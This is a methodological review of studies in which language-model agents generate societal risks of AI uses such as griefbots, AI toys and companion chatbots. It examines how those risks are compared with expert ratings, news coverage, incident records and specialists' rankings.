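The table shows the number of risks on each group's list, counted from the category tables in the paper's appendix. The agents' figures are for the representative lists that went to the raters.

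| AI use | TRL | Agents | Experts alone | Laypeople alone | Experts with AI | Laypeople with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 9 | 25 | 30 | 14 | – | – |
| AI toy | 7 | 27 | 10 | 14 | 23 | 13 |
| Griefbot | 5 | 32 | 17 | 18 | 33 | 33 |
| Death app | 2 | 26 | 7 | 20 | 32 | 23 |

The agents listed more risks than the unaided experts for every use except the chatbot, the only one of these technologies that is already widespread. In their main text, Fröhling and colleagues say the unaided experts listed 7 to 17 risks per use, but this range leaves out the experts' 30 chatbot risks. The experts' total for the death app is uncertain because one appendix table gives a count of 7 and another lists 11 risks.

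Raw counts also overstate the range of risks the agents found. Of the 31 griefbot risks the paper lists for them, seven are about mental health services, and three of those describe services facing too much demand. These near-repeats remained separate under the strict rule for merging.

### How systemic the risks were

According to Fröhling and colleagues, the expert raters judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic. The paper gives conflicting figures for the human lists. In the main text, the systemic share with AI help ranges from 43% to 63%, with both experts and laypeople at 43% on the griefbot, but the main results figure gives 24% for both. The 24% figure is better supported, because the appendix prints eight systemic griefbot risks out of 33 for each group, and the introduction also gives 24% as the lowest human share. The same calculation gives 31% for laypeople and 35% for experts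 on the toy, and 30% for laypeople and 63% for experts on the death app, so the range with AI help was 24% to 63%.

For people working alone, the main text gives shares from 12% to 43%, with one exception at 100%. These shares can't be confirmed in the same way. For example, the experts' 12% share for the griefbot would mean two risks out of 17, but the appendix lists five.

The gap between 93% and 24% also overstates the difference in the raters' answers. On average, raters called the agents' griefbot risks systemic in 78% of their ratings, compared with 52% for risks from people alone and 66% for those from people with AI help. The difference grows when the ratings are combined into a single verdict on each risk. Suppose that ten raters judge each risk, and that it counts as systemic if at least six say yes. If each rater independently says yes 78% of the time, about 95% of risks will count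 as systemic. At 52%, only about 43% will, so a 26-point gap between individual answers becomes a gap of more than 50 points between lists.

The next table therefore uses the average ratings. Each cell gives the average for the agents' risks, then for risks from people working alone, then for risks from people with AI help. The two averages for people combine experts' and laypeople's risks. The appendix has no such comparison for the chatbot.

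| Rating by experts | AI toy | Griefbot | Death app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic (% of ratings) | 86 / 68 / 54 | 78 / 52 / 66 | 78 / 63 / 63 |
| Likelihood (1–5) | 3.79 / 3.71 / 3.46 | 3.71 / 3.12 / 3.75 | 3.79 / 3.81 / 3.69 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.69 / 3.44 / 3.26 | 3.68 / 3.40 / 3.45 | 3.78 / 3.54 / 3.47 |
| Novelty (1–5) | 2.88 / 3.11 / 2.75 | 2.95 / 2.78 / 2.89 | 2.88 / 2.98 / 2.84 |
| Specific to this AI use (1–5) | 3.02 / 3.54 / 3.02 | 2.82 / 2.91 / 3.01 | 2.87 / 3.54 / 2.64 |
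| Useful for policy (1–5) | 3.73 / 3.85 / 3.65 | 4.03 / 3.16 / 3.80 | 3.96 / 3.80 / 3.69 |
| Much to learn before engaging with it (1–5) | 3.60 / 2.54 / 2.90 | 3.63 / 2.75 / 3.24 | 3.65 / 2.95 / 3.44 |

The agents' risks scored consistently higher on severity than those of people working alone, but only by about a quarter of a point. They scored clearly higher on likelihood only for the griefbot. These results contradict the paper's main text, which describes the human risks as both more likely and more severe. The human averages combine experts and laypeople, so experts' risks could still have scored higher than laypeople's.

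Novelty matters most for horizon scanning, and the agents have no advantage in it over people working alone. The differences are small, go in both directions and are not statistically significant. The agents' average novelty scores are all below 3, the midpoint of the scale, so the raters tended to have heard of these risks before. The chatbot risks, for which the paper reports only the agents' scores, were rated the least novel, at 2.64.

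The agents did best on the griefbot, where their risks scored 4.03 for usefulness, compared with 3.16 for the unaided participants' risks. This was the largest gap in usefulness. Weak human answers may explain part of the gap, because the unaided griefbot lists include entries such as "Society could collapse" and "People could lose their jobs". On the toy and the death app, the unaided participants' risks scored at least half a point higher than the agents' for being specific to the technology. Raters said they would need to learn much more before they could engage with the agents' risks.

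The paper's confidence intervals are probably too narrow because the analysis treats every rating as independent, even though each rater judged a dozen or more risks and several raters judged each risk. The analysis also tests 13 qualities in each of six comparisons, so some of the 78 results will look significant by chance.

### Which topics each group covered

The six categories behind the diversity index come from PESTEL, a standard strategic planning checklist named after their initials. Social risks made up 56% of the agents' lists and 72% of the lists from people working alone. On the index, where 1 means an even spread across the categories, the agents scored between 0.42 and 0.76 depending on the use. Unaided laypeople scored 0.24 to 0.69 and unaided experts 0.20 to 0.53. The agents had the broadest list for three of the four uses, but laypeople scored higher for the toy, 0.50 to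 0.42.

Legal risks account for much of the agents' extra breadth. They made up a third of the agents' griefbot risks and none of the unaided participants'. According to the main text, people raised no political or economic concerns, but the category tables show that economic risks made up 10% of the unaided participants' lists and 6% of the agents'. Political risks were rarer among people than among agents, though five of the agents' seven political risks were about the death app.

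Nobody covered the environment. The agents and participants listed 397 risks between them, counting repeats across groups, and not one fell into that category.

### What AI help did to the human lists

Experts produced far more risks with AI help. Across the toy, the griefbot and the death app, with six experts per use in each condition, they produced 34 risks working alone and 88 with help. Laypeople produced 52 alone and 69 with help. The same pool of raters judged the aided and unaided risks, mixed together and without knowing which was which, so this comparison is better controlled than the one with the agents. However, different people took part in each condition, and with six per group, one prolific participant could shift the totals.

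The extra risks were not reliably better. The share of "systemic" ratings rose for the griefbot, fell for the toy and stayed the same for the death app. Usefulness rose clearly for the griefbot and fell slightly for the other two. Specificity to the technology dropped from 3.54 to 3.02 for the toy, which matched the agents' score. For the death app, it dropped from 3.54 to 2.64, which was below the agents' score.

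Laypeople with AI help also worded their answers differently. Unaided laypeople worried that the death app's company would dissolve for lack of users, or that medical staff would be liable for unauthorised deaths. A separate group with AI help listed "Strain on mental health workforce grows" and "Polarized public opinion stalls policy changes". These could easily have come from the agents' list, and some may be a model's suggestions that the participants accepted unchanged.

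### What the leaders rejected and added

The leaders accepted about 75% of the agents' risks as systemic, fewer than the expert raters did. In the interviews, they were told to set aside any risk that was unclear, poorly phrased or not systemic, which invites rejection more than a yes-or-no question does. The leaders also differed from each other, with one accepting 58% of the death-app risks and another 92%.

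Fröhling and colleagues identify five reasons for the rejections. The leaders found some risks too generic, and one said of data breaches, "it's anything with AI". They doubted that other risks would arise from the stated cause, and one asked whether griefbots could bring about a collapse of social cohesion. Some wording, such as "changes in family values", was too vague for them to assess. They thought other harms, including family conflicts over assisted dying, were real but too individual. Finally, a few risks seemed beneficial. One leader could not see how an expansion of international health services was a negative, which suggests that the labelling step had failed to filter out a benefit.

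Even after this filtering, the leaders considered a large share of the remaining risks critical. They placed between 33% and 79% of them in the high-likelihood, high-impact corner of a grid. Such a list would be of limited help to a regulator deciding what to act on first.

They also thought the agents had covered the main systemic concerns well, and one admitted that a few risks were new to them in that form. Several said starting from a list spared them the "blank-page problem". They then added 19 risks of their own: six for the toy, six for the griefbot and seven for the death app.

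Identifying many of these risks requires knowing how people live with such products. A child might tell only the toy about abuse, so schools and police never hear of it. Children might grieve when a company discontinues a toy they love. Griefbots might take over funeral arrangements, which families and religious communities have traditionally made, and blackmailers could exploit what mourners tell the bots. The leaders warned that local authorities might use the death app to pressure vulnerable people, and that the app might steer women with little access to healthcare towards assisted dying. Both leaders who discussed the toy raised electronic waste from mass-produced toys, the only environmental risk in the study.

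Not all 19 additions are clear omissions. The agents' death-app list already includes systemic coercion of vulnerable people, which overlaps with the warning about local authorities. Experts with AI help had also thought of underground services, which are close to the grey market the leaders described. Another addition, that systemic framings miss lived realities, is a criticism of policy debate more than a risk of the app. The 19 also can't be used to calculate the agents' recall, because the leaders were filling gaps in a list they had just read. A proper estimate would need the leaders to write their own lists first.

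### How much of the gap is real

The agents' lead on systemic risks is partly due to their instructions. Their third prompt defined systemic consequences and required each one to have a significant impact, and the raters then judged the agents' risks using a similar definition. The participants went through the same three rounds, but most of their risks are short phrases that don't state an effect on society.

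One unaided layperson listed "Loneliness / vicious cycle" as a risk of griefbots. The agents wrote that "entrenched loneliness" increases among large segments of society, leading to widespread public health challenges and higher mortality. Both describe people becoming lonelier because of griefbots, but only the second is phrased as a systemic risk. Fröhling and colleagues observe that agents scale risks up into institutional failures, while laypeople scale them down into personal threats. An editor could rewrite both lists in the same style before anyone rates them, to test how much of the agents' lead comes from wording.

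Two panels rated the risks, and neither saw risks from both sources, which adds to the uncertainty. Raters may find a risk about overloaded courts ordinary among 15 others like it, but dramatic among risks such as boredom in class. A slightly more generous first panel could also account for a quarter-point difference in severity, but it is less likely to explain the largest differences, such as the extra learning that the agents' risks required.

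The people may also have underperformed because they worked alone. Groups normally use the Futures Wheel together, and conservation panels discuss each issue before they choose. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, put people in teams, though for a different purpose. The 11 teams, made up of 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries, used a list of companion-chatbot risks as a starting point for a Futures Wheel. Some teams received risks written by 45 AI practitioners. The others received risks from a new kind of agent pipeline, in which personas play stakeholders such as regulators or designers, pass ideas along a network, and count for more if they connect otherwise separate groups.

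The teams that started from the agents' list of risks found more risks overall and more systemic risks, which supports using agents to start a discussion. But every team started with a list, so the experiment can't show how well a team would do without one, or whether teams do better than individuals. With only 11 teams, one or two lively groups could also have influenced the result.

The 2026 CHI study compares the lists' ratings and categories but does not match risks one by one, so it does not measure overlap, recall or precision. A quick reading of the griefbot lists turns up some specific human ideas that the agents lack. One expert warned that a mourner who cannot handle the grieving process might die by suicide, another that the bot might create bad feelings about the dead person, and a layperson that it could distort real memories. The agents listed the loss of legal and cultural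 recognition for mourning rituals, which no unaided participant mentioned. These differences give some support to the study's claim that the two sources complement each other, but the study did not test whether a combined list would be better than a human list of the same length.

The study cannot show whether either side discovered real risks, because its only evidence is opinion. The raters gave the agents' risks the same average likelihood, 3.79, for a toy already in homes and for a death app that nobody has built. They may have been judging how likely each harm would be if the app existed, or just how reasonable the sentence sounded. Either way, the app's high scores don't show that agents can foresee the effects of a technology at level 2.

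The chatbot is the easiest of the four to check because many people already use companion chatbots. The experts warned that a companion chatbot may not respond properly to someone in a mental health crisis. The agents' printed list includes overloaded health services and a global rise in mental health emergencies, but not the chatbot's own failure to help. Records of incidents involving companion chatbots could show which warnings were more accurate.

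## Generated risks checked against news coverage and recorded incidents

Researchers can check the risks a model generates against recorded harms as well as opinion, using sources such as a project's incident reports or a collection of news articles. They describe the AI system to the model without saying what went wrong, ask it for possible harms, and compare its answers with the record.

The studies below used models from 2025 or earlier. None included experts listing risks from the same descriptions, so the results show which harms models name and which they miss, but not whether experts would do better.

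### Twenty-three models and one real system

CrossConnect was a small Japanese AI system that paired people from different places to exchange ideas. It matched 28 participants over five rounds, and a language model wrote a reason for each match. One developer ran it from a home office for a television broadcaster. In *From Output to Process*, Morozumi and Hayashi (2025) described CrossConnect to 23 language models. They asked each model to act as a risk expert and list 25 concrete incidents that could happen to this system, considering fairness, privacy and four other elements of AI safety. Each model did this three times, which produced 1,725 scenarios.

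A scenario counted as a hit if it accurately described an incident documented during the project. A single rater with experience in software development and technology law checked the scenarios against internal incident reports and emails. One hit, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, described a bug in one of the five rounds that left some participants with few or no matches. The rater also marked scenarios as unusable if they contradicted the system's specification, were too abstract to act on, or described a general IT problem.

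The hit rate is the number of hits divided by 25, so it is closer to precision than to recall. Suppose a project recorded ten incidents, and 14 of a model's 25 scenarios describe three of them. The hit rate is 56%, but the model missed seven of the ten incidents. Morozumi and Hayashi do not report how many distinct incidents CrossConnect had, and their definition lets several scenarios count as hits for the same incident. The best model averaged 14 or 15 hits per run, which would be a lot of separate incidents for a project with 28 participants, so repeated hits seem likely.

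| Model | Hit rate | Unusable scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick Turbo | 58.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 33.3% |
| o4-mini | 9.3% | 50.7% |

The median model scored 37.3%. More capable models did not reliably score higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and o4-mini did worse than the much older GPT-3.5, which scored 25.3%. Some of the difference between models is probably noise, since each model had only three runs and GPT-4o's hit rate varied widely from run to run.

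To explain the differences, Morozumi and Hayashi read the reasoning logs of eight models and described three approaches. Some models broke CrossConnect down into its people, data flows and technologies, then worked out what could go wrong with each. This produced specific scenarios, such as Llama 4 Maverick's warning that personal information could leak into the text explaining a match, a risk that exists only because of how CrossConnect works. Other models started from standard risk categories and filled them in, producing correct but general warnings such as hidden bias that leads to discrimination. The weakest models brainstormed from loose ideas such as malware and often failed to connect them to the system. One of GPT-4o's risks was that the server might go down. Averaging the published hit rates by approach gives 47% for models that broke the system down, 38% for those that started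 from categories and 22% for those that brainstormed.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Morozumi and Hayashi had no logs for the other 15 models, so they inferred each one's approach from its scenarios, which they acknowledge may be circular. Among the eight models with logs, the three that broke the system down into parts were all Gemini models, so something else about Google's models could explain their scores. They also found no meaningful link between hit rate and writing style, including the use of technical terms related to the system. But the model averages in the paper's appendix give a correlation of about 0.58 between hit rate and the density of those terms.

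Morozumi and Hayashi also distinguish unevenly between specific and generic scenarios. They praise a scenario about malware on the developer's home PC as specific to CrossConnect, but their example of an out-of-scope scenario is an attack through the developer's home Wi-Fi. They also credit Llama 4 Maverick Turbo with identifying a real incident because it wrote that the algorithm "has a bug" and that the results "are not generated as expected", wording that would fit almost any software. When the rater judged 173 scenarios again three months later, 98.8% of the hit decisions were the same. The rater was therefore consistent over time, but a second person might have judged the scenarios differently.

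### News coverage as the benchmark

An earlier and much larger comparison, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024), used 91,930 English-language news articles about AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023 by 266 outlets in 30 countries. About 40% came from the United States and 24% from India. Only 19% of the articles mentioned any negative impact. From these, GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted 37,689 pairs, each consisting of a description of a technology and a reported harm.

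Allaham and Diakopoulos held back 514 pairs for testing. They showed each description to GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and asked for one negative impact, in one sentence. They also fine-tuned (further trained) two models that had not been trained to follow instructions, GPT-3 and the base version of Mistral-7B, on 32,035 of the other pairs.

The answers were judged on four criteria: coherence (a complete sentence about a single impact), granularity (enough detail), relevance (a connection to the technology and the people involved) and plausibility (the impact could reasonably happen). Nearly all of the impacts GPT-4 generated (99%) were rated very plausible, but only 21% had enough detail. The figures for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B were 96% and 17%. These figures slightly overstate its performance, because 9% of its answers were not negative impacts and were excluded before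 scoring.

To compare coverage, Allaham and Diakopoulos used topic-modelling software to group the harms in the news, then labelled the ten resulting categories by hand. The table shows how often each category appeared in the 514 news items and in the models' answers.

| Category of impact | News | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as disinformation and bias | 42.0% | 26.7% | 41.8% |
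| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 9.9% |
| Economic, such as job losses | 9.9% | 24.5% | 13.9% |
| Accuracy and reliability | 7.2% | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| Miscellaneous | 6.4% | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| Physical and digital harms | 5.3% | 7.8% | 7.1% |
| Security | 2.3% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Autonomous system safety | 1.2% | 0% | 3.0% |

GPT-4 never produced an impact about AI-generated content, such as the difficulty of telling fake images from real ones, or about the safety of autonomous systems, such as crashes of self-driving cars. But these two categories made up only 16 of the 514 news items. GPT-4 differed more from the news in how often it produced impacts about economic harms and privacy, which together made up 48% of its answers and 26% of the news items. Mistral-7B-Instruct missed AI-generated content and AI governance,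 while both fine-tuned models covered all ten categories.

The instruction to name a single impact may also explain the missing categories. A model that always gives the most obvious harm will omit the less obvious ones, even if it would have included them in a list of 25. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not test longer lists.

The fine-tuned models also had an advantage. Their training examples came from the same news collection as the test, so training should produce a similar mix of topics. The random split was by pair, not by article, and an article that reported several harms contributed several pairs with the same description. A fine-tuned model could therefore have been trained on a test description paired with a different harm. The comparison also used only categories, so a model could miss the reported harm and still match. If the news item was about a chatbot spreading election rumours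 and the model wrote about biased hiring, both counted as societal.

Models trained on news also reproduce its gaps. In a shorter account of the work, *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) point out that alienation and loss of agency appear in the research literature on AI harms but were missing from their news categories, and so from the fine-tuned models' answers. Their next study, described below, examined news coverage instead of testing newer models.

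### Harms that GPT-4 left out of its stories

*Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) compared harms in stories written by GPT-4 with harms that people had imagined. The benchmark was 50 types of impact that generative AI could have on the news, grouped into ten themes. These came from an earlier study in which a varied group of people wrote stories about the future. Barnett and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the name of each theme, had it write ten stories per theme, and checked which of the 50 types appeared.

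Nine of the ten stories on the theme of "well-being" involved mental harm, two involved addiction, two involved damage to someone's reputation and none involved physical harm. Other themes were similarly lopsided. All ten autonomy stories were about machines acting autonomously, and none was about people losing their orientation. Most education stories were about students learning about fake news, and none covered literacy.

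The lack of physical harm in GPT-4's ten stories is less surprising than it sounds, because the study was about AI in the news media, where physical injury would usually be an indirect effect. Ten stories are also too few to show that GPT-4 would never mention it. But when Barnett and colleagues specifically asked for stories about physical harm, GPT-4 wrote about anxiety and paranoia.

Naming the harm worked better for most of the other types, and GPT-4 depicted 39 of the 50 adequately. The 11 failures included discrimination, where Barnett and colleagues suspect the model's content moderation was the cause. They also included machine autonomy, even though GPT-4 wrote about it in all ten autonomy stories, so a failure in this test does not prove that a model has no information about a harm.

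In a survey of 234 people, stories about the 39 successful types averaged 3.94 out of 5 for plausibility. As with the news comparison, rating individual items did not show what was missing from the set. Someone who asks a model for "well-being risks" and gets ten believable answers could easily assume the list is complete.

### What news and incident records leave out

The risks a model generates can also differ from those in a record because the record is skewed. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used GPT-4o to classify the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 45% of the South African articles and 25% of the Israeli ones. Within the United States, they appeared in 26% of articles from right-wing outlets and 40% from centre-right outlets. The same model output could therefore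 appear to underrepresent or overrepresent these risks, depending on which news coverage it was compared with.

Outlets could also mean different things by the same category. In the discrimination category, right-wing outlets reported that ChatGPT might be biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of colour. A comparison by category would count these reports as agreement.

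Incident databases inherit many of these problems. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC, draw mainly on news and trade media. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main limitations of using such records as evidence. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the underreporting of AI harms as systemic and suggests treating database totals as a lower bound for most types of harm. A generated risk may therefore have already occurred even if it matches no recorded incident.

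The incident record also has to cover the same subject as the list. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, more than a third of the labelled incidents, 2,394 in total, had nothing to do with weaknesses in language models. They included discriminatory hiring tools and wrongful identifications by facial recognition. It would be unfair to count them as omissions from a list of language-model security risks.

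Risk lists written by people don't match recorded incidents well either. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, 2025) compared 869 entries in the AI Incident Database with risks named by researchers in the MIT AI Risk Repository and by developers in their model documentation. Malicious use made up 22% of the incidents, 17% of the researchers' risks and 4% of the developers'. The shares for misinformation, in the same order, were 13%, 6% and 10%. Rao and colleagues see both categories as blind spots, perhaps because these harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

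By contrast, socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the researchers' risks but only 4% of the incidents, and overreliance and loss of human agency made up 7% and 2%. Rao and colleagues describe the researchers' focus on these risks as forward-looking, because such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace to a cause. They may be right, but the incident data would look the same if the researchers were overestimating these harms.

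Scoring generated risks against a record of last year's harms would reward a model for repeating last year's headlines but give it no credit for finding a new threat. Most of the systemic risks in the study by Fröhling and colleagues would also score badly, whether or not they were sound, because no single event could confirm a claim such as overloaded health services. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor partly addresses these problems by recording hazards as well as incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reported that it contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, but the event itself must already have happened.

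### Training-data leakage and tests on later incidents

A model may name a harm because it read about the incident during training, in which case the test measures memory instead of foresight. This training-data leakage may have affected the 2024 comparison, since news articles and the AI Incident Database are public and GPT-4 may have read some of the articles used. Leakage should inflate a model's score, so it can't explain why GPT-4 missed whole categories, but it does make any matches weaker evidence of foresight. The same problem is more obvious with tools that look up past incidents. *RiskLens*, for example, ranks historical incidents by their relevance to a new product, so scoring its output against the same incidents would only test its search function.

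The CrossConnect benchmark largely avoids leakage because its incidents came from private records. But CrossConnect had already run when the models received its description. If whoever wrote the description knew what had gone wrong, they may have unintentionally included details that pointed to the problems.

A fairer test would use incidents that happen after the model has written its list. For companion chatbots, the researchers could choose a date and give the model and a panel of experts the same description, based only on documents published before that date. The model and the panel would each list the 20 risks they consider most important, and the researchers would publish both lists so that nobody could change them. The model could search the web, as long as it finished by the chosen date.

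A year later, coders who didn't know the source of each risk would match both lists to new incidents. They would have to use the date each incident happened, since old cases may enter a database at any time. They should report both the share of listed risks that occurred and the share of incidents that each list covered, so that 14 versions of one correct prediction would not count as 14 successes. A risk with no match after a year would remain undecided. The conservation scanners waited about ten years before they reviewed their first list, and some AI risks may take as long to occur.

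The test also needs a simple baseline, such as a list of the previous year's most common incident types. In Rao and colleagues' data, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15% of incidents, so anyone who lists deepfake fraud is almost certain to be right and deserves little credit for it. The most informative result would be how many incidents of a new type each side had listed in advance.

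Researchers who don't want to wait could take an older model without web access and score the risks it generates against incidents that happened after its training data ended. The AI Incident Database could supply many of these incidents. It had 869 entries in January 2025 and 1,460 by the time of the 2026 count, although some of the additions may be older cases. The results would apply to a model that is already out of date, and the researchers would have to avoid choosing systems because they knew those systems had later caused trouble. They would also need experts' lists from the same period, because experts now know what has happened since.

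## Model rankings compared with expert priorities

The comparisons with news and incident records mostly tested whether models could name risks, because a scenario counted as a hit wherever it came in the model's list. A horizon scan depends just as much on ranking risks, but few researchers have compared models' priorities with those of experts. In the two studies that compared whole lists, the models named much of what the experts cared about but ranked it differently. The experts' own ranking was not always a reliable benchmark.

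### Five models on the risks of AI in lung medicine

In *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, published in September 2026, Guido Marchi and Lorenzo Corbetta gave the same prompt to five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Interventional pulmonology is the branch of lung medicine in which doctors guide instruments into the airways and chest. AI can help them interpret images and steer towards a suspicious lump. Each model had to list ten risks of AI in this specialty, in order of priority. For each risk, it had to give a description, a mechanism, the people affected and a way to reduce it, and score its impact and likelihood from 1 to 5. The prompt contained no example risks and did not define the scores.

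Claude Sonnet 5, which had written one of the five lists, then sorted all 50 statements into eight domains. Two people checked the sorting. The last column of the table shows each domain's average impact multiplied by its average likelihood.

| Domain | Statements | Models that raised it | Impact | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical error (diagnosis, navigation) | 9 | 5 | 4.33 | 3.44 | 14.9 |
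| Automation bias and over-reliance | 6 | 5 | 4.17 | 4.00 | 16.7 |
| Bias, inequity, poor fit to new settings | 8 | 5 | 4.00 | 3.62 | 14.5 |
| Reliability over time | 5 | 4 | 4.20 | 3.00 | 12.6 |
| Deskilling | 5 | 5 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 14.4 |
| Explainability and accountability | 9 | 5 | 3.33 | 3.67 | 12.2 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 4 | 4 | 4.50 | 2.75 | 12.4 |
| Alert fatigue and workload | 4 | 4 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 11.3 |

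The five models ranked similar kinds of risk highest. Of the ten risks they ranked first or second, six concerned technical error and four concerned automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. These two domains account for only 15 of the 50 statements, or an average of three in each model's list of ten. If a list with three such statements were ordered at random, two of them would take the top two places one time in 15, so it is very unlikely that all five models produced this result by chance. Shared training data could explain the similarity, however, so the five rankings should not be treated as independent.

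Deskilling is the loss of skills that doctors stop practising because AI does the work. It appeared on every list but never above third place, and its average rank was 4.8. All five models also raised the domain of explainability and accountability, but none placed it higher than fifth.

Because the list was limited to ten risks, a missing risk may be one the model ranked lower or one it failed to identify. Claude listed nothing about cybersecurity or alert fatigue, but it may have ranked them eleventh and twelfth. The same may be true of informed consent, dependence on a single supplier and the environmental impact of AI, none of which formed a domain of its own. Asking for 30 risks would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

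### What the specialists' survey measured

Specialists seemed to take deskilling more seriously than the models did. For *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) surveyed 118 specialists in ten countries in May 2026, and 89% agreed that deskilling was a research priority, a higher share than for any of the survey's other 11 statements. Marchi and Corbetta therefore call deskilling the specialists' highest research priority in their study of the five models, and they count the contrast with the models' rankings among their most important findings.

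The survey does not support that description. Only one of the 12 statements was about research priorities, and it mentioned only deskilling. The statements it outscored covered other subjects, such as the clinical value of AI (87% agreed) and the importance of training on simulators (86%). A specialist could call deskilling a priority and still consider misdiagnosis more urgent, but the questionnaire had no statement about misdiagnosis. The models had to rank deskilling against nine other risks, a much harder test. They also ranked risks rather than research topics, and a danger that doctors already understand well may need action more than research.

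Marchi and Corbetta acknowledge that the two instruments measured different things. Responses to the survey's statements about particular risks suggest that the real gap may be small. Among the specialists, 73% worried that routine use of AI would erode existing skills, 83% worried that trainees would never acquire them, and 81% considered automation bias clinically relevant. These figures don't clearly rank deskilling above automation bias, so they don't contradict the models' order.

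A model's list could also help draw attention to automation bias. Only 38% of the specialists knew the term before reading its definition in the questionnaire, whereas all five models raised the problem unprompted. To find out whether the models undervalue deskilling, researchers would have to give the specialists the same task and ask them to rank ten risks of their own.

### Scores that support only each other

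Each model's ranking closely matched its own scores for impact and likelihood. Marchi and Corbetta multiplied the two scores for each risk and found that the correlation between these products and the ranks was between −0.86 and −0.93, depending on the model. The correlation is negative because the top risk has the lowest rank number and usually the highest product.

This shows that the models were consistent, but not that they had good reasons for their order. Each model gave its ranks and scores in the same answer, so it could have chosen scores to fit an order it had already settled on. A model that put alert fatigue first for no reason, and scored it 5 for both impact and likelihood, would have looked just as consistent.

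A priority is unsupported if nothing outside the ranking justifies it. The prompt called for a mechanism and a remedy but not for evidence, so a reader can't tell a well-founded likelihood score of 4 from a guess. Some of these risks do have evidence behind them. Marchi and Corbetta cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Citing this study alongside a score would give readers something to check and dispute, but it was observational and came from another specialty, so it isn't enough to decide where deskilling belongs on a list for lung medicine.

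Evidence cannot determine how to combine impact with likelihood, so whoever ranks the risks has to choose a method and state it. Cybersecurity has the highest average impact in the table and the lowest average likelihood. A hospital that cares most about the worst case would rank it first, but it ranks sixth when impact is multiplied by likelihood.

Some of the models' ranks are also separated by small differences in score. When the average ratings are multiplied, deskilling is half a point behind technical error on a scale that runs to 25. The average for technical error includes some statements that the models ranked low, so the gap between the leading items was wider. Even so, a half-point difference means very little when nobody has defined what a rating of 3 or 4 means.

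### Research priorities for the next pandemic

An older comparison on a topic outside AI found a similar pattern with a much better expert benchmark. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* (Song, Adeloye and colleagues, 2024) collected research ideas from members of the International Society of Global Health and merged them into a list of 163. 42 experts scored each idea on five criteria: feasibility, reduction of the disease burden, potential to change current approaches, practical application, and equity. Each idea's final score, between 0 and 1, was the average over the five criteria.

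In July 2023, Song and colleagues used a single-sentence prompt to ask ChatGPT 3.5 for the greatest research priorities for pandemic preparedness, in order of importance. It returned 14 priorities. The table shows where the experts and ChatGPT ranked the main themes.

| Theme | Experts' ranks (of 163 ideas) | ChatGPT's ranks (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and medicines | 1 | 1, 2 |
| Support from international bodies | 2 | 8 |
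| Surveillance | 3 | 3 |
| Supply chains | 4, 8, 14, 19 | 9 |
| Vulnerable groups | 6, 9, 11, 12, 16 | 10 |
| Public behaviour | 15 | 6 |
| Links between human and animal health | 20 | 5 |
| Economic and social impact | outside the top 20 | 14 |

Song and colleagues found a counterpart in the experts' top 20 for every ChatGPT priority except economic and social impact. But they matched priorities by broad theme, which hid some differences. For example, they treated the two sides' first choices as equivalent, although ChatGPT wrote mainly about developing new vaccines and approving them faster, while the experts wanted to expand production in low- and middle-income countries. Nine of the experts' top 20 priorities name such countries, while none of ChatGPT's 14 do.

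Song and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's priorities were grounded more in theory and the experts' more in recent practical experience. This is plausible because the experts had just lived through shortages of medical supplies, and ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021. But the experts also scored every idea for equity, and their criterion on disease burden drew their attention to low- and middle-income countries, while ChatGPT received no criteria. Leaving equity out of the average moves surveillance from third to first among the experts' top 20, and support from international bodies from second to about sixth, much closer to ChatGPT's eighth. The scoring criteria may therefore explain some of the difference that Song and colleagues attribute to practical experience.

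The experts' ranks are also imprecise. The first idea scored 0.860, with a 95% interval from 0.805 to 0.900, and the tenth scored 0.800, with an interval from 0.743 to 0.850. Because these intervals overlap, a difference of a few places between the experts' ranking and a model's may not be meaningful.

The ChatGPT result is probably out of date. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a Stanford University project that retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Most had weakened or disappeared within 15 months of publication. ChatGPT 3.5's answer is more than three years old, and nobody has repeated the comparison with a current model given the experts' five criteria.

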